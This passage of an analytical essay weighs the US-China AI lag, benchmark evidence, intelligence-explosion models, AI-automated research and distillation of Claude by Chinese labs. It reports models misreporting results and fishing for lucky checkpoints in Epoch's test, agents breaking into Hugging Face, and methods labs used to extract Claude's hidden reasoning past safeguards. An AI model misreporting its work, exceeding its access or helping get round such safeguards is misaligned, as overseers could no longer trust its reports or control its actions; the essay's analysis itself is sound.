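Several stronger Chinese models came out after K3. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 tied with K3 on the Artificial Analysis index in August at 60 points, against 62 for Fable 5 and 63 for Anthropic's newer Opus 5, according to Techmeme's *Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with max reasoning scores 60*. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* places the model roughly at the frontier in coding benchmarks for AI agents. It is weaker in general knowledge, and on Z.ai's own coding test it completed 34.5 percent of tasks to Fable 5's 39.5 percent. Z.ai also delayed releasing the weights because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The delay hints at a real advance in hacking,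 though it is weaker evidence than a test score would be.

In September, the electronics and car maker Xiaomi took the lead among open-weight models with MiMo-V2.6-Pro. It scored 46 on a revised Artificial Analysis index, ahead of xAI's Grok 4.6 at 44, according to *'Better than DeepSeek'* (Franzen, 2026). Fable 5.1 scores 53 on version 4.3 of the index. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on November 23 and says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. This evidence doesn't compare the models directly with Mythos Preview, and one of them may be closer to it than K3 was.

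Forecasts from the summer had Chinese developers matching Mythos Preview between late December 2026 and early March 2027. Z.ai's chief executive told Elon Musk in June that the company would have a "Mythos-class" model before the first quarter of 2027, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns*. scaling01 extended the trends on Epoch's index and projected a match on December 23 for Moonshot and December 31 for Z.ai. The trend for Chinese record-holders as a group gave March 7, 2027, eleven months after Mythos Preview.

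Those projections used a preliminary score of 155.5 for K3. Starting from the later score of 157.3, a developer improving at Moonshot's 13.8 points a year would reach 161 in a little over three months, by late October. The actual date depends on releases, however, and Moonshot normally leaves six months between major models, which would make its next one due in January. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Z.ai has missed its planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5, and may not have the model ready until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The newspaper's anonymous sources blame the delay on American measures against copying, and say new limits on chips would be to blame for any further delay. A day later, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned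 that the lag could reach nine months.

No Chinese model has been shown to match Mythos Preview in eight months, which is already longer than the three to six months that Bessent gave in April. This is what we would expect if he was quoting the backward-looking gap and Mythos Preview was a real jump in hacking. The evidence is thinner for general ability, because the jump there was small and a Chinese model could have closed the remaining few points this autumn without any evaluator publishing the score.

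### Private tests and an interested government

CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which has a stake in the result. When CAISI published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek, its parent agency, NIST, released a statement in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report was "clear that American AI dominates". Some of the tests on which Chinese models trail most are also private, so outsiders can't check whether they are fair. On PortBench, a private test that CAISI wrote, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, they scored 74 and 81 percent.

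There are good reasons to trust the results anyway. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the scores, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to check that it was running the model properly. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, it used a special prompt from Z.ai; scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. More importantly, Epoch AI, a private group that uses different tests, gets similar results. It places V4 Pro just below GPT-5, as CAISI does. It places GLM-5.2 below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025, a lag of at least seven months, compared with CAISI's estimate of six.

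CAISI keeps tests private to prevent developers from tuning their models to them. Such tuning can raise a benchmark score much more than it improves the model at ordinary work. DeepSeek's own tests put V4 Pro about two months behind the American frontier, but CAISI found it was eight months behind. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but the model scored 42 percent on PortBench, well below the older Opus 4.6's 60 percent. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 test vision or agent work, and none tests hacking or serious mathematics.

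Clark suspects that Moonshot sacrificed some of K3's general ability by tuning it to the benchmarks, and thezvi also expects it to do worse in practice than its scores suggest. Clark's suspicion deserves somewhat less weight because he co-founded Anthropic, which competes directly with Moonshot. American companies have the same incentive to tune their models to benchmarks.

Tuning probably isn't the whole explanation, because Chinese models also trail on hard tests that anyone can obtain. ExploitBench is public, and so are the hacking puzzles on which V4 Pro scored 32 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 71 percent. Private tests also tend to be newer and harder, and under the logistic formula the gap is wider on harder tests even without tuning.

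Item response theory gives each model a single ability score, which works less well when a model is strong at some tasks and weak at others. K3 came first in web design and far behind in mathematics, so its score is an average of very different results. A month or two is a reasonable estimate of China's lag for someone who cares mostly about software, but it is too short for someone who cares about cyberattacks.

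### Models that outsiders can't test

Nearly all of these comparisons use released models, so they leave out models that developers are using only internally. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, six weeks before the announcement. A forum comment from the spring, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, puts Kimi K2.6 less than two months behind the best released American model, but about six months behind when Mythos's internal use is counted.

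The American lead may have grown since then. Axios reported on November 24 that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The report relies on insiders and does not quantify the difference, so it can't be reliably added to the table. In July, scaling01 had already argued that K3 seemed to have caught up mostly because American companies were holding back their best work.

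Chinese companies have unreleased models too, so the six weeks for Mythos Preview should be subtracted from the American lead to the extent that Moonshot and Z.ai also delay releasing finished models. Their delays are probably shorter, since scaling01 estimates that American companies' more thorough safety testing could add about a month to the true gap. Z.ai's decision to hold back the GLM-5.3 weights suggests that this could change.

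If American companies do stop releasing their strongest models, Chinese ones could draw level on every public leaderboard while the real gap widens.

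## How a lead could grow when AI does AI research

The American lead will grow only if something speeds up US progress more than China's. AI research done by AI could do that. If better models speed up the research that produces the next models, the country with the best model gets the largest speedup. Developers call the fully automated form of this research feedback loop recursive self-improvement. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) traces the idea to the British mathematician Jack Good, who coined the term "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Many people conclude that whoever achieves recursive self-improvement first will have an unassailable lead.

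### Bostrom's comparison of lag and takeoff

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out when that conclusion would hold. He compared the lag between a leader and its nearest rival with the length of the takeoff, meaning the time AI needs to get from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In past races for nuclear and space technology, the lag was mostly between a few months and a few years.

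If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will almost certainly finish it before any rival starts. If it lasts decades, several rivals will go through it at the same time, with none far ahead. A takeoff of months or years could produce either outcome.

A leader that finishes alone might gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. This is much more than strategic leadership, since a country could win most of its disputes with China for decades without coming close to world domination.

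One of Bostrom's examples happens to suit Bessent's numbers. Suppose that AI needs nine months to get from human level to the "crossover", the point at which the system itself does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to get from there to superintelligence. A leader that is six months ahead finishes in month 12, and the follower doesn't reach the crossover until month 15. So a six-month lead could be decisive if the whole takeoff took a year. (With a three-month lead, the follower would reach the crossover just as the leader finished.)

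Bostrom expressed the speed of a takeoff as the effort going into improving the system divided by the difficulty of improving it further. Both probably rise as AI gets better, so whether the takeoff speeds up depends on which rises faster.

### When the loop accelerates

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to answer that in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They hold the number of chips fixed and look only at software, by which they mean the algorithms, data and training methods that determine how much AI a given set of chips can deliver. A simplified version of their model is

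growth rate of S = k × R / S^(1/r)

S is software quality, R is research effort and k is a constant. The denominator represents ideas getting harder to find as software improves. The important number is r, the number of times software quality doubles each time total research effort to date doubles.

As long as people do the research, R grows about as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, R grows in step with S, because software that is twice as good lets the same chips do twice as much research. Replacing R with S gives

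growth rate of S = k × S^(1 − 1/r)

If r is above 1, growth speeds up as software improves. If r is 1, software keeps doubling at a steady pace. If r is below 1, progress slows down even though AI is doing all the work, so full automation does not guarantee an explosion.

Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. That is about 20 percent less time at r = 1.5, 11 percent less at r = 1.2, and 35 percent more at r = 0.7.

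In an August 2025 follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They added an initial speed-up from switching to AI researchers and a limit on how good software can get. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that the explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would fit more than ten years into less than one.

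If three years of progress happened in one, at an even pace, a six-month lead during that year would equal 18 months of progress at the old rate. That would be a serious advantage, though probably well short of world domination. If ten years of progress happened in one, the same lead would equal five years.

These probabilities are informed guesses. The range for r includes values at which the feedback loop would die out and values at which it would keep accelerating. Both Forethought papers also draw heavily on estimates from a single study, by Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), a limitation acknowledged in the forum version of the paper.

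### Two countries six months apart

Suppose two countries follow the same path, with one six months behind the other. In the table, the leader's software quality is set to 1 at month 0. In the steady case, quality doubles every six months. In the accelerating case, the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 20 percent less time than the one before, which corresponds to an r of about 1.5.

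| Month | Leader, steady | Follower, steady | Ratio | Leader, accelerating | Follower, accelerating | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 12 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4.9 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 18 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 17 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| 24 | 16 | 8 | 2 | 148 | 17 | 8.6 |

The leader stays twice as good as its rival in the steady case, but becomes about nine times as good by month 24 in the accelerating case. The two cases are still hard to tell apart after a year, and most of the difference between them appears in the last six months.

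The lag is six months throughout, even in the accelerating case, because each of the follower's figures is the leader's figure from the row above. An analyst who measured the lead only in months would see no change, even as six months came to represent a larger and larger gap in capability. This is the strongest version of Bessent's argument, because a small lead at the right time would be enough, without a jump like Mythos.

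The formula can't hold for long, however, because the doubling times add up to 30 months, at which point the leader's software would be infinitely good. The seventh doubling would take about a month and a half, which is often less than it takes to train a large model. So the curve has to flatten at some point, and if it flattens soon enough, the follower closes most of the gap six months later. The leader's best chance to use its advantage is during those six months.

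### How much of the research AI does

American developers say that AI has started helping to build better AI. In May, Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 455* that AI already automates "a major component of AI R&D", mainly the coding. In June, Anthropic said that Mythos and other recent advances had brought it closer to recursive self-improvement. It also called for "the option" of a temporary global pause. Chow reports that critics dismissed this call as marketing hype.

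The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, the median member of its research organization was using more than $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. AI agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor, up from less than one in May.

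An agent's working day is not equivalent to a person's, so we can't conclude that AI now does three quarters of the research, and OpenAI doesn't claim that it does. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks, which runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings, and found that high-level planning made up a tiny share. People still choose the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Researchers were each running more experiments than ever, but they also had more chips to run them on.

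Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that by November, agents were completing 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

That unevenness matters because of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that says the parts of a job that don't get faster limit how much the whole job can speed up. If AI does half of the work a hundred times as fast and people do the other half at the old pace, the whole job gets done not quite twice as fast. If AI does 90 percent of the work at that speed, the whole job gets done about nine times as fast. Raising AI's share from half to 90 percent therefore speeds up the work much more than making the automated half faster still.

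Google is more cautious than its competitors. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) reports that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists Google's warning thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached. FutureSearch estimates a roughly 30 percent chance that Google will report crossing such a threshold by the end of 2027.

Chinese developers also want AI that improves AI. In March, Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's MiMo models, told a state-backed technology forum that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year, and that there was already a practical path to it. In Moonshot's demonstrations, its Kimi K3 model wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for AI chips, which matched or beat the widely used Triton on the supported tests. K3 also designed and checked a chip for a tiny model built like itself,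 in a single 48-hour run without human help. Clark notes that Moonshot doesn't say it used any of this work in training K3. The demonstrations show K3's skill, but they don't show how much of Moonshot's own research AI does.

### Whether AI can find new ideas

In October, Epoch AI published a test of whether models can invent something as useful as a recent human discovery (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The paper that introduced it was too recent to be in the training data of the two models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and was told to develop a new training technique that would beat a strong existing one.

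On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. But its technique made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15 percent when Epoch compared results after similar training times and excluded out-of-scope gains. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, although the model reported that it had.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs so that one run would score well by luck. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned it in its write-up, and Sol left it out of its own. Automation saves less time if a person has to check every result for problems like this.

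Newer models did better but still didn't solve the task, even though they had probably memorized the human method. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding that method. Fable 5.1 attempted the same but stopped after several failed experiments. So part of the difficulty is carrying out ideas, as well as having them.

The test sets a high bar because it uses a human method that had worked, and most human research projects don't produce one. A fairer comparison might be with the average researcher given the same 3,000 hours, who could easily have found nothing. The test also covers only one method, so the 15 percent could be quite different for another.

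Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues tested AI agents on less well-defined work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents the main research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer them. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers outright. A second model with different supporting software failed in the same way.

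According to the team's essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, some of the agents' early ideas impressed the reviewers, but the agents dropped these ideas after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day, answered criticism by adding caveats, and left more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. This looks like a failure of judgment more than of technical skill, though the co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or got stuck on their first approach.

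The essay acknowledges that the study's sample of two papers is small, that the reviewers knew an AI had written the submissions, and that the lead researchers are known skeptics of an intelligence explosion. Epoch AI's results and a November test by Hong (2026) point the same way, which makes bias a less likely explanation. In Hong's test, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of six models met the standard that Epoch expects of its own employees.

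Research agents are now good at engineering and poor at judgment, but their judgment may improve soon. Clark cites METR's measurements of the longest tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks take humans. That length was four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and about six hours for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. It grew tenfold in 21 months, then ninefold in the next 12.

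### Falling returns and scarce chips

The futurist Ramez Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve AI but doubts that this feedback loop can run away. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), he calculates that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that each further gain takes much more effort than the last, that developers have kept up the pace only by spending exponentially more, and that the data show no runaway acceleration. He also concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

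Naam is so far from Forethought's median of 1.2 probably in part because the simple model assumes research needs only AI labor. Research also needs experiments, and experiments need chips. Suppose a doubling of software quality raises effective research effort by only *a* doublings, where *a* is less than 1 because people still do some of the work or because experiments must wait for chips. Growth then accelerates only if *a* × r is greater than 1.

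With r at 1.2 and *a* at one half, the product is 0.6, and each doubling takes 26 percent longer than the one before. At r = 1.2, progress accelerates only if *a* is above 0.83. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" and expects it to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Better software partly offsets this constraint by reducing the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. How much this helps is one of the main open questions about the loop.

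Small gains may also run out. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* looks at a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In October 2024, human researchers cut the time by 21 percent with Muon, a new method based on original mathematical work. Contestants credited AI with helping on four recent improvements. In a separate project, an AI system made a piece of chip code for the protein-folding program AlphaFold over 15 percent better than the best human version. The experts who had set the problem said its strategy was like that of the best humans, "but executed better". Better execution is valuable, but the gains from it are limited, and further progress would eventually require another new method like Muon.

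I don't think the lack of visible acceleration settles much yet. At r = 1.2, starting from six-month doublings, the pace would be only about 60 percent faster after 20 months. METR's estimates of the recent speed-up at Anthropic range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. A loop of that strength could therefore be running, and nobody could distinguish its effect from that of more chips and staff.

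### When the follower enters the loop

In the worked example, the follower entered the loop six months after the leader. If the follower never entered it and kept doubling every six months, the leader would be almost 19 times as good as the follower by month 24, instead of nine times.

China seems unlikely to stay out of automated AI research permanently. Its developers are already working on it, and the engineering skills it requires are among Chinese models' strongest. The follower may even need fewer resources to start than the leader did, because it knows what works. It could also shorten its lag by copying. If the lag fell from six months to three, the leader would be about 3.5 times as good as the follower at month 24.

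A shortage of chips would hurt the follower much more. In the simple model, a country with one fifth of the leader's chips, roughly what Bessent projects for China in 2028, would take five times as long for each doubling, and by month 24 the leader's software would be about a hundred times as good as the follower's. The model overstates the gap, because five times as many researchers working in parallel don't make five times the progress, but the loop would still multiply an advantage in chips far more than a few months' head start.

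The leader may also choose to slow down. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks this summer, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes for a slowdown. A two-week pause does little to reduce a lead, but if the leader alone had paused for three months in the worked example, it would be about two and a half times as good as the follower at month 24. A leader that feared sabotage by its rival, or wanted to stay in front, would have a strong reason not to pause, even when its staff thought the next step was dangerous.

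Timing is the weakest part of the argument for Mythos. The loop has to accelerate before China matches the capability that starts it, and in the worked example the leader's advantage barely changes in the first year. OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher is still more than a year away. At their recent pace, Chinese developers will have matched Mythos Preview well before then. The head start from Mythos Preview will therefore matter only if American developers have used it to build a new lead by the time AI can do the research on its own.

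## How new capabilities reach rivals

How soon Chinese developers match Mythos Preview depends partly on how much they have to work out for themselves. They can learn from American work through announcements, papers, open-weight releases, distillation, hiring and theft. What they gain ranges from a single fact, in the case of an announcement, to the whole model, if they steal the weights.

### Knowing that something works

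When a company announces a breakthrough, its rivals learn within a day, at no cost, that the breakthrough is possible, which helps them decide where to spend their money. If a lab gives a research idea a one in five chance of working, success has to be worth at least five times the cost for the idea to be worth trying. Once a competitor has made the idea work, success only has to be worth slightly more than the cost.

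A company can keep rivals from learning of a success only by staying silent about it, and companies that need customers and investors rarely do. Anthropic, for example, withheld Mythos Preview from the public but published its test scores.

The best-documented case began on September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model. OpenAI said it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. It also published charts showing that o1 improved with more training and more time to think. It kept the algorithm secret and hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

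DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview. It released R1, along with the weights and a detailed paper, on January 20, 2025, a little over four months after o1-preview. R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 79.2 percent for the finished version of o1.

The core of DeepSeek's method was simple. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and a program checks which are right. Each answer then gets a score:

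A = (r − average r in the group) / standard deviation of r in the group

Here r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If four answers out of sixteen are right, each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely. In an experimental version called R1-Zero, this training raised the model's score on the same competition from 15.6 to 71 percent without any worked solutions to imitate. DeepSeek had published the algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1, so it already had an important part of the method.

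American security agencies give distillation much more of the credit. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, published by the NSA, CISA and FBI in September 2026, lists a dozen American models that the agencies say DeepSeek used to train R1 and its general model V3. Most of these models, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, came out after R1. Some of them could have helped with later updates, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the period the agencies give. GPT-4 and GPT-4o came out early enough to help train R1, but neither was a reasoning model.

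OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, but did not publish it. DeepSeek's researchers later denied copying OpenAI's reasoning, though they accepted that their base model had probably absorbed AI-written text from the web. Moonshot released a reasoning model that used a similar approach on the same day as DeepSeek's R1. Rediscovery is the most likely explanation for the central method, even if DeepSeek took other training data from American models.

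### Papers and open weights

After DeepSeek published the R1 paper, the method spread much faster than DeepSeek had found it. Within a week, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced the effect in a tiny model playing a number game, for about $30 of computing. In November 2025, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, noted that some Chinese labs had started building general-purpose models only after DeepSeek's success. He wrote that many Chinese companies needed just six months to come close to the best open models (quoted in Willison, 2025).

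Papers are free to read, but they usually leave out the training data and the experiments that failed. American frontier companies also publish far less about their methods than they once did. DeepSeek and Moonshot still publish a great deal, so American labs now get ideas from them too. In 2025, Moonshot published two results that any American developer could use. In February it showed how to use Muon, the training method mentioned earlier, on larger models, and in July it published a way to stop Muon from destabilizing very large training runs.

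When a developer releases a model's weights, others can use the model itself and train their own models on its answers. In July 2025, the American chipmaker Nvidia released reasoning models that it had built from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 weights and trained on answers written by DeepSeek's R1, as DeepSeek's license allowed. American frontier models are mostly closed, so Chinese developers now gain less from American open-weight releases than they did when Meta's Llama models were among the best open ones, but they still gain something. The US agencies' list of models whose outputs Moonshot used for training includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released with open weights.

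Downloading the weights takes hours, but running them can be expensive. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* said that, to run well, K3 needs racks of Nvidia chips costing $4 million to $6 million per rack. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* suggests that Moonshot has a practical reason to give the weights away, because other companies can then supply that hardware. Lambert reported in July that Xi had directly committed China to an open-source strategy.

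Washington may restrict the flow of capabilities from China to American companies. *The Distillation Panic* (bayesiansapien, 2026), a summary of an essay by Lambert, reports that the argument over distillation has led to congressional bills and an executive order affecting American companies that build on Chinese models.

### Distillation on an industrial scale

The developer of a closed model still has to show the model's answers to customers, and a rival can collect those answers in bulk and train its own model on them. The most valuable part is the chain of thought, the reasoning that comes before the answer, because a model trained on it learns how to reach a solution. AI companies routinely use the same method on their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese labs get access mostly through resellers that open thousands of accounts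 with false identities or stolen cards.

Anthropic published its first figures in February, in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It told US senators in June that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. The longest account is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, which covers seven Chinese labs. Here are its estimates of how many exchanges with Claude each campaign involved:

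| Disclosed | Lab | Period | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | not stated | over 150,000 |
| February | Moonshot | not stated | over 3.4 million |
| February | MiniMax | not stated | over 13 million |
| June | Alibaba | April to June | nearly 29 million |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| September | Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
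| September | Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

Outsiders can't check these numbers, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. The counts also overstate how much training data the labs collected. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own models' work. It is confident only that Moonshot saved some of those exchanges.

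Even a small share would be useful, though. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, puts the usual dataset for this kind of training at around a million prompts. At $25 per million output tokens (word fragments), a million answers of 4,000 tokens each would cost $100,000, which is very cheap for a company training frontier models. Distillation can also happen quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

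Anthropic has tried to make Claude's answers harder to collect and less useful. It looks for accounts that behave alike, asks users it suspects to prove their identity, and shows a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text. The labs have found ways around some of these measures. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the coded reference that Claude returns in place of its reasoning, opened a new session, and got Claude to turn the reference back into text. Another lab tested more than twelve thousand requests to find wordings that exposed Claude's reasoning, then used those at scale. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began preventing new accounts from editing the earlier parts of a conversation, a common step in these workarounds.

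The US agencies recommend going further by subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. This could spoil a training set without alerting the lab, but it could also give legitimate customers bad answers. Defenses on Anthropic's servers cannot stop a lab from buying conversations that others have recorded. Martindale (2026) calls this route elusive in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought such transcripts and that MiniMax used a shell company to run its own reselling service.

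The recent measures against distillation may be working. Anonymous sources blamed them for the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5. The sources could be making excuses, but if they are right, distillation was contributing a lot to Z.ai's progress.

The Chinese responses have mostly questioned the accusers' motives. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Alibaba had not answered that newspaper's request for comment. Martindale reports that by September, China was threatening countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

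### Did Kimi K3 learn from Claude?

The argument became much sharper in July, when Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of building K3 through large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had gone public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes outside experts who called the accusations "political" and pointed out that a model's output is not copyrighted. The copyright point is a fair objection to the word "theft", but it is irrelevant to whether Moonshot copied Fable.

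Xian's timeline is too short, because Fable 5 first came out five weeks before K3. That is still not enough time to train such a large model from scratch, though it might allow a late round of fine-tuning. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. Labs mostly use distilled answers early in post-training, the phase after the model has learned from general text, and a long period of reinforcement learning follows.

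In September, the US agencies repeated their claim that Moonshot had extracted significant Fable 5 data for K3. Anthropic's report from the same month does not support this. It describes Moonshot's traffic as going overwhelmingly to Opus, an older and weaker line of models, and Z.ai is the only lab it describes as targeting Fable. The evidence that Moonshot distilled Claude is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it distilled Fable in particular.

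The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why K3 did so well on general tests and so badly at exploit development. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain little about hacking. UK AISI and CAISI switched those safeguards off when they tested the American models, which revealed skills that a distiller could hardly have copied.

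This explanation is plausible, but the scores fit independent engineering about as well. K3 also trailed badly on the hardest mathematics, which safety filters don't block. When partial credit is counted, its ExploitBench score was not far below that of Opus 4.8 with safeguards off. If K3 was trained on Opus's outputs, it came close to Opus's exploit ability despite the filters. K3 was much further behind Mythos and its successors, but a lab working entirely alone could have ended up equally far behind.

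Anthropic's research also complicates the filter explanation. The company found that a model distilled from a frontier model can gain dangerous cyber and biological skills even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, because better general reasoning improves its performance in them too.

Moonshot did a lot of K3's engineering itself. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses Moonshot's own design, Kimi Delta Attention, in some of its layers, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Claude's answers don't reveal how to build such a model or keep its training stable. Distillation probably saved Moonshot some time on training data and reasoning, but nobody outside the company can say how much. Measuring the time saved would require training K3 again without the copied data.

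### Common skills copy better than rare ones

Suppose a lab collects a million ordinary exchanges with another lab's model. If one in ten involves everyday programming, the lab gets 100,000 programming examples, but if one in 100,000 involves a browser exploit, it gets only ten examples of exploits. The lab can ask for exploits directly, but it then needs suitable problems, a way to check the answers, and a model that doesn't refuse the requests. If the model succeeds once in twenty attempts, each good example takes twenty attempts on average.

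Long tasks add another difficulty because small errors compound, as they do in the simulated network attack. If the teacher gets each step right 99.5 percent of the time and the student 98 percent, the teacher finishes a five-step task about 98 percent of the time and the student about 90 percent. On a hundred-step task, those rates fall to about 61 and 13 percent. A student that has only seen its teacher's successes may also be unable to recover from its own mistakes, which it has to learn by practicing.

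Lambert expects copying to help most when a lab is getting started in a new field where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics, because a first batch of good answers gives reinforcement learning something to build on. He also notes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. In 2025, the OpenThoughts project found that a small Qwen model taught reasoning better than R1 did, even though R1 scored higher on tests.

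A determined lab can still target a rare skill. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai built hacking puzzles from public databases of software flaws and tried to collect solutions from American models, according to Anthropic. It tried Fable first but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. It then collected solutions from another American company's top model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. This campaign may have contributed to GLM-5.3's gains in hacking. If so, Fable's strong safeguards only led Z.ai to get its solutions from a competitor with weaker ones.

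### Hiring and stealing

Researchers who change jobs bring knowledge that transcripts and papers leave out, such as which promising ideas failed and how to rescue a failing training run. In 2025, Wu Yonghui left Google to lead AI research at ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent. The new employer can wait months to benefit from such a move, and what the researcher knows about the old employer becomes outdated. Companies can sue over stolen documents, but they can't make people forget what they know, and California mostly refuses to enforce agreements not to work for a competitor.

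Chinese labs don't seem to depend on such hires. A 2025 study by researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never left China to study or work.

Theft can give a rival documents that a new employee couldn't legally bring. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, began copying confidential files about its AI chips and supercomputers in May 2022, while building ties to Chinese technology companies. He took more than a thousand files, and Google did not discover the copying until December 2023. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Files like these could save a rival years of trial and error, but it would still have to make the chips and build the data centers.

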